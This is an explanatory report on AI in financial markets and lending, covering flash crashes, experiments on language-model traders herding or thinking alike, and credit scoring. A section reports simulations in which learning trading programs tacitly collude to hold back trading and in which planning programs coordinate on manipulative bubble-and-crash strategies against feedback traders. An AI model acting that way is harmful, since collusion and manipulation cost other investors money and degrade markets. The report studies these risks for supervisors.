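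According to one of the chapter's footnotes, however, the AI-powered mutual funds that Chen and Ren studied traded less than similar funds run by people, which helps explain their better returns. Both results can be true because they cover different kinds of fund. They suggest that AI alone does not make a fund trade more. The fund's goal, its trading costs and how often its managers let the model change the portfolio also matter.

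More trading would not necessarily be bad, either. Abbas and colleagues wrote in a 2024 post that if such strategies became widespread, they could make markets deeper and more liquid. The first half of Adrian's sentence, on faster rebalancing, therefore has some support, as long as the claim is limited to some funds. The second half, that these funds amplify swings when many models respond to similar signals, remains a reasonable inference from a small amount of data.

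### Flash crashes with and without a fault

Adrian suggests that future flash crashes may come more from AI systems reacting in parallel than from coding errors.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling because of worries about Greek government debt. In the early afternoon, a large fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. It set the program to trade at 9 percent of the market's recent volume, with no limit on price or time. US regulators later found that high-frequency traders first bought many of the contracts and then began selling them, often to one another. These trades raised volume, so the program sold faster, even though few buyers were keeping the contracts.

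Other traders, who profit from gaps between futures and share prices, spread the fall to individual shares. Many market makers paused or withdrew, and some shares briefly traded for a cent. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down about 1,000 points, or 9 percent, on the day. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading gave buyers time to return, and prices recovered most of their losses within about half an hour. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders he never meant to complete, which they said contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

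The company's selling program followed its instructions, which mistakenly treated high trading volume as a sign that plenty of people wanted to buy. The crash then developed as that program interacted with others that used different strategies.

On 1 August 2012, a simple software fault caused Knight Capital, one of the biggest US market makers, to lose more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A technician had failed to copy new trading software to one of eight servers. The new software reused a setting that switched on an old, defective function on that server. While processing 212 customer orders, the server sent out millions of orders, and Knight traded some 397 million shares. The firm needed a rescue within days. Some of the shares' prices moved sharply, but the wider market did not crash.

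The 2010 crash weakens the contrast Adrian draws, because it shows that programs working properly could cause a flash crash long before generative AI. But those programs had different strategies and reacted to each other, while he is worried about many systems making the same decision. August 2007 is a closer match because, as Danielsson notes, funds running the same quantitative strategies sold their holdings together. That sell-off unfolded over days, while Adrian is in effect predicting a similar one at the speed of the 2010 crash.

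A crash driven by similar models is plausible, but there is little evidence that such crashes will become more common than those caused by coding errors. Generative AI helps firms write trading software faster, and more new software could mean more faults like Knight's. A faulty program might also start a fall in prices that similar models then deepen.

### Recent market falls

Officials do not appear to have blamed AI trading for any major market fall in 2025 or 2026. AI's role would be hard to prove, because investigators can trace an order to a firm, and sometimes to an algorithm, without learning whether machine learning influenced the decision.

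Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, had grown to more than $20 billion in under two years by using borrowed money to make concentrated bets on AI-related shares. When those shares fell heavily in July 2026, the fund received many margin calls, which are lenders' demands for more cash or collateral, according to Fortune's *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (2026). It sold most of its listed shares to Citadel, a much larger hedge fund, within 24 hours and reportedly at a discount of about 10 percent, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *美监管机构传唤华尔街大行 调查暴亏的AI对冲基金Situational Awareness* (2026).

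The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, sent subpoenas to banks that had dealt with the fund. 金融界's sources said the inquiry was meant to gather information, and nobody had accused the fund of breaking the law. The turmoil cost the trading firm Jane Street $15 billion that month, and the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England began asking banks about their exposure to large trading firms, according to now財經's *英美據報加強審查銀行對交易公司風險敞口*, a Hong Kong summary of a *Financial Times* report.

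The episode is a good example of the feedback described above, because falling prices led to margin calls, which led to hurried sales at a discount. Nothing in these reports suggests that an AI program chose the fund's trades or that similar models caused the fall. A fund with borrowed money and concentrated holdings can get into this position whether a person or a program picks its investments.

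Ashishkumar Chauhan, head of India's National Stock Exchange, blamed algorithms for turmoil in the exchange's closing auction. He said traders should retrain their algorithms instead of asking the regulator to change the auction (Lai, 2026, *NSE chief blames algos for India closing auction turmoil*). His exchange runs the auction, so he has an interest in blaming algorithms. He was also talking about algorithms in general.

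Official accounts of volatility in 2026 have stressed other causes. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, points to disrupted energy supplies, concern about government debt and repeated changes in what investors expect AI companies to earn. The Bank's market contacts said that hedge funds contributed to a rise in French government bond yields by reducing their leverage. The Bank notes that many hedge funds in government bonds borrow heavily and follow similar strategies in several countries. So investors can crowd into the same trades without AI, and supervisors may struggle to tell how much AI adds.

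The Bank of England's warnings about AI trading have become more prominent. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the Bank was using scenarios and simulations to study herding.

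In June, Breeden said that autonomous trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison and might need new rules (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). Hall warned in November that such agents could threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The committee's November assessment considered what might happen when several agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*). These warnings all concern what AI could do as firms use more of it.

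### Old causes, faster crises

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI will make financial crises faster and more intense without creating new fundamental causes. They trace almost every crisis since 1763 to the same three weaknesses. Heavy borrowing leaves institutions unable to survive small losses. In a panic, everyone wants the safest and most liquid assets. And because the financial system is complex and opaque, firms don't know which other firms they can trust.

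They argue that a bank or fund tries to make as much profit as it can without going bankrupt. On perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 it focuses on profit, but on the remaining day it is trying to survive, so it stops lending, hoards cash and sells whatever it can.

When a shock hits, an institution has to decide whether to run or stay. Running means selling assets and withdrawing loans, while staying means holding on or even buying. An institution may fail if it stays during a real crisis, but if it runs from a false alarm, it needlessly sells at a bad price.

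In an invented example, a fund that sells early loses 3 percent if the scare passes and nothing if a crisis follows, while a fund that holds on loses 30 percent in a crisis and nothing otherwise. Selling has the lower expected loss if the chance of a crisis is above about 9 percent. If rival programs will sell within seconds, and a fund still holding the assets in a crisis would therefore lose 60 percent, that threshold falls to about 5 percent. Each fund becomes quicker to sell because it expects the others to sell quickly, even though the news is no worse.

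Danielsson adds that AI systems could influence each other without exchanging messages. If one system withdraws from a market, prices move, and other systems may treat the move as information and withdraw too. If they keep learning from such moves, they effectively train one another. Researchers have begun to test such behavior in laboratory markets. Danielsson expects trading systems to react in milliseconds or seconds and liquidity to disappear over minutes or hours, while central banks' measures take days or weeks. If a private system predicts that help will come too late, it has another reason to withdraw.

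AI may also be least reliable in a crisis. According to figures cited by Danielsson and Uthemann, a typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43, so even a very large dataset contains few examples. Each crisis also differs in its details, and there is no data on how banks will react to the next one. Users may therefore come to trust a model that has performed well for years but learned little about crises.

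The two economists therefore predict that AI will reduce everyday volatility but make extreme events worse. If they are right, a long calm period would not show that AI had made markets safe. Their prediction is consistent with the IMF's finding that sudden jumps in individual share prices have become rarer, but that finding doesn't show what happens in a crash.

Danielsson and Uthemann's paper is a theoretical argument supported by historical examples, with no estimate of how much AI has changed any crisis. Its claim that the causes are always the same is hard to disprove because the three weaknesses are so broad. The IMF's 2024 chapter listed complex interactions between autonomous AI agents as a possible new form of risk, while Danielsson and Uthemann treat similar interactions as a new way for old weaknesses to do damage. Under either view, it would help for supervisors to limit leverage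 and make sure that firms hold enough cash, even if nobody could predict how the AI would behave in a crisis it drove.

### When AI could steady a market

Danielsson and Uthemann also explain how AI could stop a fall. If a program estimates that a shock is not too serious, the profitable decision is to hold or to buy shares that have become too cheap. Its speed then helps, because it can start buying before a spiral develops and so contain a shock that might once have grown into a crisis.

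Such buyers could make a fall much smaller even if they bought less than the leveraged funds sold. In the earlier feedback calculation, those funds sold $400 million of shares for every 1 percent fall, and a was 0.5. Suppose other AI funds, trained to look for bargains, bought $200 million for every 1 percent fall. Net selling would halve, a would drop to 0.25, and a 2 percent shock would end as a fall of about 2.7 percent instead of 4 percent.

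The IMF chapter similarly suggests that AI might find new trading opportunities and so lead investors to follow more varied strategies. AI-driven algorithms might also keep working in a wider range of conditions than older ones, which would make flash crashes less likely and keep more liquidity in the market under stress. A fund that used AI to adjust its borrowing often, in small steps, might avoid having to sell everything at once.

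However, varied strategies would steady a market only if they stayed varied when prices fell. Two funds can use different models and still borrow from the same bank, and if that bank demands cash from both, both have to sell. In the example above, the bargain hunters help only if they have money to spend and no risk limit that stops them from buying. To judge whether AI would steady a market, a supervisor would therefore need to look at the funds' loans and risk limits as well as their models.

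## Experiments on whether AI traders herd or collude

The July warning depends on the assumption that many AI systems will react to the same news in the same way. Because trading records rarely show whether AI chose a trade, researchers have tested this mainly in simulated markets, where they can control the news and read every decision. In these experiments, language models seldom copied other traders but often reached the same view independently. Simpler learning programs also learned to collude, a risk that Adrian's July post does not mention.

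### Copying and thinking alike

Suppose fund A sells its bank shares. Fund B would hold its shares based on its own research, but it sees A selling and copies it. Now suppose both funds ask the same language model about the same inflation figure, and both get the answer "sell". They make the same trade at the same time, although neither knows what the other did.

Economists often use "herding" to mean only copying other traders. Adrian uses it more broadly, and is mainly concerned that many funds' systems will react alike to the same information. An experiment could therefore find no copying without contradicting him. Regulators would also need different remedies for the two problems. Hiding traders' orders from one another would make copying harder, but it wouldn't stop two funds with the same model from making the same trades.

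### A classic herding test

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve System economists Hansen and Lee repeated a well-known herding experiment with language models as the traders. Cipriani and Guarino published the original in 2009, using 32 financial professionals.

The traders deal in an asset that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader privately sees a white or blue signal. White points to 100 and blue to 0, and either color is right 70 percent of the time. The traders act one after another and can see all earlier trades, while a market maker raises the price after a purchase and lowers it after a sale. Before learning the color, each trader states what it would do for white and for blue. A trader that would buy on white and sell on blue is using its own information, but one that would buy on either color is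 ignoring it, and is herding if most earlier trades were purchases.

In a harder version, the asset's value has only a 15 percent chance of changing. Otherwise it stays at 50 and everyone trades at random. Informed traders know when there is news, but the market maker doesn't, so the price responds too weakly to earlier trades and copying them can be the most profitable choice.

In one session, for instance, earlier traders had made four purchases and one sale. An informed trader knows that nearly all of them had real information, so each purchase multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by about 2.26, and each sale divides the odds by the same number. Three net purchases bring the odds to about 11.5 to 1. A blue signal, which is bad private news, cuts them to 4.9 to 1, a probability of 83 percent, so the asset is still worth 83 on average. The market maker suspects that most trades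 are random and multiplies the odds by only 1.17 per purchase, which gives a price of 62. The trader should therefore buy regardless of its signal. Claude 3.7 left the earlier trades out of its calculation, valued the asset at 30 after a blue signal and chose to sell.

In an update with the same title, Hansen and Lee (2026) compared the professionals with AI agents in this harder version. The AI results are averages over four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. For the last column, the prompt also explained how to maximize profit.

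| Share of decisions | Professionals | AI agents | AI agents guided to maximize profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought on white, sold on blue | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Traded on one color only | 20.1% | 2.6% | 21.9% |
| Made the same trade on either color | 12.0% | 0% | 59.5% |
| Of which, followed the majority | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |
| Did not trade on either color | 16.5% | 0% | 0% |

The ordinary AI agents never followed the majority, even though doing so would have been profitable in 37 percent of their decisions. Hansen and Lee concluded that more AI trading might mean fewer bubbles. However, the professionals didn't herd much either, copying others only about six percentage points more often than the AI agents did. The larger difference is that people often declined to trade.

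The agents also avoided herding partly because they mistakenly neglected the trading history and market trend, considering either one in less than 10 percent of their explanations. With a prompt that corrected this mistake, they followed the majority in nearly half of their decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 per decision. Trading firms have a strong incentive to make the same correction. Hansen and Lee note that even profitable herding can add to short-term volatility, and that prices may reverse quickly when new information arrives.

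The agents' accuracy depended heavily on what the signal colors meant. They used their signals correctly 98.5 percent of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad news, but only 50.8 percent of the time when the researchers swapped the meanings. After the swap, the agents traded the wrong way on both colors in a quarter of decisions. Models that learned the same human associations could make such a mistake at the same time.

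The experiment cannot show whether AI traders respond the same way to the same information, because it gives each agent its own signal. Different signals lead to different trades, which looks like healthy variety. If all the agents had received the same white signal, as real funds receive the same inflation figure, nearly all would have bought, even without copying one another.

### Similar answers from separate models

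There is stronger evidence that AI models make similar forecasts. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) compared AI models' long-term forecasts of US stock-market returns with those of individual investors. The standard deviation was 3.96 percentage points among the investors and 0.87 among the models, so the investors' forecasts were about four and a half times as spread out.

*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) tested three models on live markets. Each day from February to November 2026, Zhang's system separately asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek whether to buy or sell 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology. When all three models gave a buy or sell call on the same stock, all three calls were "buy" 97 percent of the time in calm markets and 95.6 percent of the time when the market had fallen over the previous month or so.

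The three models' errors had a correlation of 0.96. This made them equivalent to 1.03 independent advisers by a standard formula, 3/(1 + 2 × 0.96). The majority was right 59.9 percent of the time, compared with the 64.9 percent Zhang calculated for independent models of the same quality.

These figures overstate the agreement somewhat because Zhang did not count "hold" as a call. "Sell" made up 27.5 percent of DeepSeek's calls and only 1.8 percent of Claude's, so most of DeepSeek's sell calls must have come when at least one of the other models made no call. The high error correlation is also partly automatic, since three models with the same "buy" call must be right or wrong together. The models' shared advice was to buy, including after falls, and the period included an autumn sell-off in which the Nasdaq-100 lost almost 20 percent. Funds with spare cash that followed this advice would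 have supported prices, which is the opposite of what Adrian fears.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models trade alike for reasons other than seeing the same bargain. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured how each responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. They then removed that response and compared what was left, such as reactions to recent trends or analysts' views. This remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Averaging across more models could not reduce the variance below 0.010, so about half of it was shared among the models.

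The correlation was higher between more capable models. Having the same developer made no significant difference, so a fund might gain less variety than it expects by switching to another company's model. The sample is small, though, with only seven models. They make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent.

Copies of the same model can make different choices, because developers usually build some randomness into a model's answers and each copy may have a different trading record to consider. In the simulated markets in *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026), copies of the same model made different price forecasts for every model tested except Gemini 3 Flash. But the differences mostly cancelled out, and for 14 of the 15 models, markets made up of copies of one model either produced a bubble every time or never did.

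### When agreement helps and when it hurts

Agreement among traders is useful when they are right. Ross and colleagues tested this in a simulated market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They started with traders who placed random orders and gradually replaced them with language models. The more models took part, the closer the price stayed to the true value. When all the traders were models, the price differed from the true value by an average of 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model. Random traders are an easy benchmark to beat, and the experiment included no human professionals.

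The researchers then showed every agent eight comments in each round, all of which said that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 percent too high. With only AI traders, the average pricing gap rose to between five and seven times its level in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42 percent of the time. This is the best laboratory support for Adrian's concern about parallel reactions, but the test was severe because the comments told the agents to trade on the lower estimate and no agent had a different source of news. Real traders would see some disagreement and could check the claim.

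Models can also misprice an asset without any false news. Saxena and colleagues used AI models to recreate a 2008 experiment in which six participants repeatedly forecast a price over 50 periods. The market price was the average forecast plus a dividend of 3, divided by 1.05. If everyone forecast the fair value of 60, the price was (60 + 3)/1.05 = 60. If everyone forecast 100, the price was about 98, so a shared forecast far above fair value was nearly correct. Human participants had produced bubbles in five of six such markets. Of the 15 models, five produced bubbles at least some of the time, three stayed at or very near 60, and seven made smaller or less regular errors.

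Mixing the models did not reliably calm the market. When the researchers put six different models together, bubbles appeared in about half of 50 runs, although only two of the six formed bubbles among their own copies. In another test, they placed Gemini 3 Flash with five bubble-prone agents. Among its own copies it had always forecast 60, but here it learned to follow the trend. It earned an average of 535.5 points per period, compared with 387.9 for the others, and made the price swings sharper. GPT-5 Mini also changed its forecasts but dampened the swings.

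This weakens the idea that a greater variety of models is enough to make markets safe. A model that prices an asset correctly on its own may join a bubble if doing so is more profitable. However, participants in this experiment earned points for accurate forecasts, not for trading profits, and nobody could bet against the bubble. A well-funded short seller might have ended it sooner.

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) had 20 copies of the same model trade a share worth 14 for profit over 20 periods. DeepSeek V3 kept the price almost exactly at 14. With Llama 3.1 70B, the typical error was more than 10, but with the newer Llama 3.3 70B it was only about 0.2. If many funds used the same model, an update could therefore improve or worsen all their trading at once.

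The agents generally expected recent price rises to continue, and they acted on their forecasts much more consistently than human investors do. People often expect a fall but put off selling. That inertia can cost an investor money, but it spreads sales over time. Ouyang and Sui could make bubbles larger or smaller by changing the prompts, so the instructions firms give their models matter as well as which models they choose.

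The risk can also depend on the type of AI. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, as investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund. The Q-learning investors coordinated well, but when the fund's assets might default, they withdrew too much and made the fund more fragile. The language models formed more varied beliefs and coordinated less well, according to the working paper behind the article (Kazinnik, 2026).

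*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examines how much damage AI selling could do, which the findings above don't show. The researchers simulated a crash about as large as the one in May 2010. When they added 400 agents that sold when prices fell, the drop grew from 9.2 to 17.3 percent. They chose agents that would sell into a fall, so the result shows how large the effect could be, not how likely it is.

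Copying and thinking alike could also reinforce each other. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) show mathematically that if agents defer to one another more under stress, their actions become correlated even without a shared shock. The numbers in their model are illustrative, and they call fitting the model to real market data the central open problem. The agents in the herding study, which Lee co-wrote, traded in a calm laboratory with no threat of failure, so the low level of copying there may not hold in a panic.

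### How trading programs learn to hold back

Collusion normally means that rivals agree to compete less. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found that trading programs could reach a similar result without exchanging messages. In the paper's simulated market, some speculators know more than others about an asset's value, while "noise" traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons. The economists replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs and compared the programs' profits with those in a competitive market.

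A hypothetical example shows why traders earn more by holding back. Two traders, A and B, know that a share priced at $50 is worth $60. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

| Shares bought | Final price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 each | $55.00 | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| A buys 3,750, B buys 2,500 | $56.25 | $14,063 | $9,375 |
| About 3,333 each | $56.67 | $11,111 | $11,111 |

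Traders A and B earn the most combined when each buys 2,500, but either can gain $1,563 by buying more while the other sticks to 2,500. If they meet only once, both therefore buy about 3,333. If they meet repeatedly, B can respond to A's large order by trading aggressively in later rounds. Each such round costs A $1,389 compared with cooperation, so two rounds more than cancel the gain.

A Q-learning program can discover this from experience. It keeps a table with a score for every order size at each recent price. It usually picks the order with the highest score but sometimes tries another at random. After each round, it updates the score of the order it used:

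new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + γ × best score in the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and γ sets how much weight it gives to future profits. Both are between 0 and 1. If γ were 0, the program would count only the current round's profit and would favor the larger order.

Suppose A tries 3,750 shares at random. It earns more in that round, but the price ends at $56.25 instead of $55. B's table has separate scores for the higher price, and B has learned to place large orders there. The next few rounds are less profitable for both, which lowers A's score for the original large order until the smaller one scores higher. The same happens when B experiments. In the end both usually buy 2,500 shares, although the price is the only information either program has about the other.

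This "price-trigger" strategy works only if traders can detect a large order from the price. Dou and colleagues found that it emerged when noise trading was low and many other investors paid little attention to information about the asset. When noise trading is heavy, B can't tell whether A or a random buyer raised the price, so the punishment stops working.

The programs then learned to trade cautiously for a different reason. A random price move causes bigger gains and losses on a large order than on a small one. If bad luck causes a heavy loss on a large order, that order's score drops and the program stops using it, so the score is never corrected. After a lucky gain, the program keeps using the order, and the score soon falls back to reflect its normal profit. Programs with this bias all become too cautious. Goldstein (2026) called the price-trigger strategy "artificial intelligence"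 and the learning bias "artificial stupidity".

Either way, the market becomes less liquid and its prices reveal less information. In the invented example, the price moves only halfway to its true value when traders cooperate, compared with two-thirds of the way when they compete. That costs other investors money, but it is not a crash. It supports Adrian's argument only indirectly, because prices fall further in less liquid markets.

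Market makers might learn something similar. Cont and Xiong (2024) found that competing AI market makers settled on wider spreads than those in a competitive market, as reported in *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024). Wider spreads would take away some of the savings that AI is supposed to bring investors on ordinary days.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion" because the economists themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. The objection matters in law, where a prosecutor may need evidence of an agreement, but it matters less for financial stability because investors face the same prices whatever the behavior is called.

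A more technical criticism is that basic Q-learning needs a table of limited size, so researchers have to divide prices and orders into coarse steps. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) warns that this can distort what the programs learn. A real trading firm would probably use a more flexible method and test it against many kinds of rival.

Programs also need time to learn to collude. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) showed that a newer learning method could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods in a simulated market for ordinary goods. In 36 percent of simulations, the programs had learned punishments strong enough to make a one-period price cut unprofitable. Fifty thousand periods would last about 200 years if each were a trading day, but just over two trading days if each were a second. Fast traders therefore seem most likely to learn collusion in a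 live market, though a firm could also train its programs in simulations beforehand.

### Bubbles and crashes by design

Goldstein described a more dangerous possibility at the ECB's Sintra forum, about three weeks before Adrian's post. Reuters' *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* quoted him on 1 July as saying that algorithms could coordinate on a manipulative path of prices, "creating bubbles leading to crashes". He was referring to programs in a simulation, not trading systems caught manipulating a real market.

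His slides attribute the result to a second study with Dou and Ji. That study appears to be the one in Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, whose abstract describes the same behavior. Its speculators can plan ahead, while those in the collusion study mainly react to what has worked before. The planning speculators share the market with feedback traders, who buy because prices have risen and sell because they have fallen.

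The AI speculators buy aggressively at the same time. This raises the price above the asset's true value, which attracts the feedback traders. The speculators then sell to the feedback traders at the higher price, and because the speculators sell together, the price drops sharply. They can also push the price below its true value and buy from feedback traders who panic. As in the collusion study, the speculators coordinate without communicating.

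The planning programs settled on these destabilizing strategies when feedback trading was strong. This is plausible in a real market, since trend-following funds and investors with borrowed money can behave in much the same way. But a real speculator would risk being left with overpriced shares if rivals sold first, and market authorities look for this kind of manipulation. The study shows that planning programs can find the strategy, but not that it would work despite those risks.

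In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the forum, Goldstein (2026) argued that studying each algorithm alone is not enough, because each learns from a market that includes other algorithms. A firm could test its program thoroughly and still miss behavior that appears only when the program interacts with a rival's.

Adrian knew of this research. Dou and colleagues thank him in their 2025 paper, and he raised the possibility of collusion in his Sintra speech. He may have left collusion out of the July post because parallel reactions to news are easier to explain or require fewer assumptions about how AI will develop.

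The IMF's 2024 chapter discussed collusion and also warned of uncertainty about how different investors' AI models could interact. Having many participants in a market usually reduces a single trader's power to distort prices, but it would not protect the market in the same way if they all shared the same mistaken view.

### What could differ in a real market

Two simplifications in the experiments probably make AI look safer than it would be in real markets, because each removes a way for an initial fall in prices to cause more selling. Ouyang and Sui did not let their agents borrow, so no lender could force them to sell. In the market that Ross and colleagues built, the market maker always offered to trade at a spread of 0.5 percent, while real market makers can widen their spreads or leave.

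Other features of the experiments may exaggerate the danger. Most used standard models with identical instructions, whereas a hedge fund may add its own data, prompts and risk limits, so two funds that start from the same model could end up with quite different strategies. The models also didn't trade against humans and were compared with them only through earlier experiments. In a real market, a cautious pension fund or a bargain hunter could limit a mistake that spreads freely among 20 copies of one model.

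The results also go out of date quickly. The four models in the herding test came out in 2024 and early 2025, and Llama's pricing errors almost disappeared between two versions. If Ross and colleagues are right that more capable models act more alike, newer models could improve individual investors' decisions but make their remaining mistakes harder to diversify away.

A more realistic test would give AI agents and human professionals the same public news, let them borrow, and allow market makers to withdraw. Researchers could then vary how many agents used the same model and measure how much further prices fell after a shock. None of the experiments described here combines all these features, so they cannot yet measure the amplification Adrian warns about.

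## AI in credit assessment

Similar lending models can all refuse the same borrower, just as similar trading programs can all sell the same share. Widespread refusals would build more slowly than a wave of selling, but they would affect households and small businesses directly. In the July post, Adrian credits AI with better fraud detection and broader data in lending, but all his examples of trouble under stress come from trading, and he doesn't explain how AI lending would spread a crisis. Central bankers and economists have described parts of the process elsewhere, and lending data from recent shocks offer a partial test of it.

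### From application to decision

*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) describes how lenders handle car loans in the United States. Dealers arrange about 90 percent of these loans and can send a buyer's application to several lenders at once. The application lists the buyer's address, income and housing costs. Each lender generally buys a credit report from one of three national bureaus. The report usually includes a FICO score, a widely used measure of how reliably a person repays debts. Lenders also use scorecards built by outside companies. Software then approves the application, rejects it or passes it to a credit analyst.

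The main number behind the decision is the probability of default, the chance that the borrower will fail to repay. A traditional model, called logistic regression, adds up weighted facts about the applicant and converts the total, z, into a probability:

probability of default = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A total of −3.89 gives a probability of 2 percent. If a recent missed payment adds 0.71, the total becomes −3.18 and the probability doubles to 4 percent.

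The lender then works out how much it expects to lose:

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure

Loss given default is the share of the debt that the lender fails to recover, and exposure is the amount the borrower owes at the time of default. On a $10,000 loan with a 2 percent probability of default and a 45 percent loss given default, the expected loss is $90, or 0.9 percent of the loan. A lender can refuse any loan whose expected loss is above a chosen limit, or charge riskier borrowers a higher interest rate. Higher rates help only up to a point, because they also make the loan harder to repay.

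### What machine learning and wider data add

Logistic regression normally gives each fact the same weight for every applicant. Many machine-learning models instead use decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they earn more than $40,000 and, if so, whether they changed jobs this year. Gradient boosting combines many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. In these models, a missed payment can count heavily for one applicant and hardly at all for another.

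Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *How do machine learning and non-traditional data affect credit scoring?*, measured the gain at a Chinese online lender by comparing its own machine-learning score with traditional models on about 344,000 personal loans from 2017. The figures below give the probability that each model would rank a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

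| Model | Chance of ranking the pair correctly |
|---|---|
| Traditional model with credit card data | 0.594 |
| Traditional model with phone and online shopping data added | 0.607 |
| Lender's machine-learning score | 0.639 |

Out of 100 such pairs, the machine-learning score would get about 64 right and the card-data model about 59. Most of the improvement came from the method and less than a third from the extra data. The borrowers were risky, with 22 percent of the loans ending in default, so the gain could differ for ordinary bank customers.

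In the United States, Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael (2022) found that extra data mattered more. They compared an online platform's decisions with those a traditional model would have produced. The traditional model would have raised the probability of rejection by 70 percent, and about two-thirds of the difference came from the extra data. The borrowers who benefited most were "invisible primes", people with low credit scores and short credit histories who rarely default.

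*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) provides the cleanest comparison with human judgment, using 140,000 car-loan applications that a lender assigned at random to people or software. The software's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate, equivalent to about 93 defaults instead of 100. The published version of the paper reports that people did about as well as the software on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones.

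Similar evidence exists for small businesses. *Fintech Credit Risk Assessment for SMEs*, an IMF working paper (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), analyzed 1.8 million loans from a Chinese online bank and found that machine learning with large datasets predicted defaults better than a conventional bank scorecard.

Machine learning benefits some groups of borrowers more than others. Gambacorta and colleagues cite a study of US mortgages in which it lowered the estimated risk of about 65 percent of non-Hispanic white and Asian borrowers, but only about 50 percent of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

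### How fraud detection works

Lenders use credit models to estimate whether an applicant will repay and fraud models to estimate whether the application is genuine. Simple fraud programs check for contradictions, such as a Social Security number that doesn't match the address. Machine learning can also find links that a clerk would miss, such as 20 applications under different names from the same phone. In a 2024 survey reported in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), 64 percent of UK financial firms were using AI to detect fraud or planned to.

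Because fraud is rare, even a good fraud-detection model mostly flags honest people. If 100 of 100,000 applications are fraudulent, a model might catch 90 of them and wrongly flag 1 percent of the honest applicants. With those 999 false alarms, only about 8 percent of the flagged applications would be fraudulent. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.2 percent would raise that share to about 31 percent.

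Someone still has to check the alerts. This could be harder in a crisis, when many honest people change jobs or addresses at the same time and a program trained on data from calmer years may flag them as suspicious.

### How a shared score can cut off credit

The Bank of England says that if many lenders' AI models rely on the same open-source components or data, a hidden error could lead them all to underestimate the same risk and lend too cheaply. If the loans then went bad, several large lenders would lose money at the same time and reduce their lending to everyone. The Bank compares this with the 2008 financial crisis, which arose partly because lenders collectively mispriced risk.

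Lenders that share a model could also cut credit before any of them has lost money. Suppose a group of borrowers has a 2 percent probability of default, and lenders lose 45 percent of the amount owed when a borrower defaults. The expected loss is 0.9 percent. If a recession begins and the company that supplies the score raises the group's probability of default to 4 percent, the expected loss rises to 1.8 percent. Every lender that uses the score and has a limit of 1.5 percent then stops lending to the whole group at once, even if it has plenty of money.

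With separate models, the cut in lending would be more gradual. An expected-loss limit of 1.5 percent corresponds to a default probability of about 3.3 percent, so a lender whose own model estimated 3 percent for the group would keep lending. Different limits would also soften the cut, since a lender that accepted an expected loss of 2 percent would keep lending even if it used the shared score.

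The cut can then cause the defaults the model predicted. Suppose the new estimate of 4 percent was too high, and only 200 of the group's 10,000 small businesses would have defaulted with normal access to credit. If one in 20 of the other 9,800 cannot repay its current loan without a new one, another 490 default, raising the default rate to 6.9 percent. The 4 percent estimate now looks too low, and a model retrained on these results would raise it further.

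Lenders may not discover the mistake, because they never see whether the people they refused would have repaid. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend shared algorithms against most objections but find a version of this one perhaps the most compelling. They simulated people choosing repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs. When everyone shared information, an early run of bad luck could put them all off the better option. Groups that kept their information to themselves collectively identified the better option more often.

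### Lending models under stress

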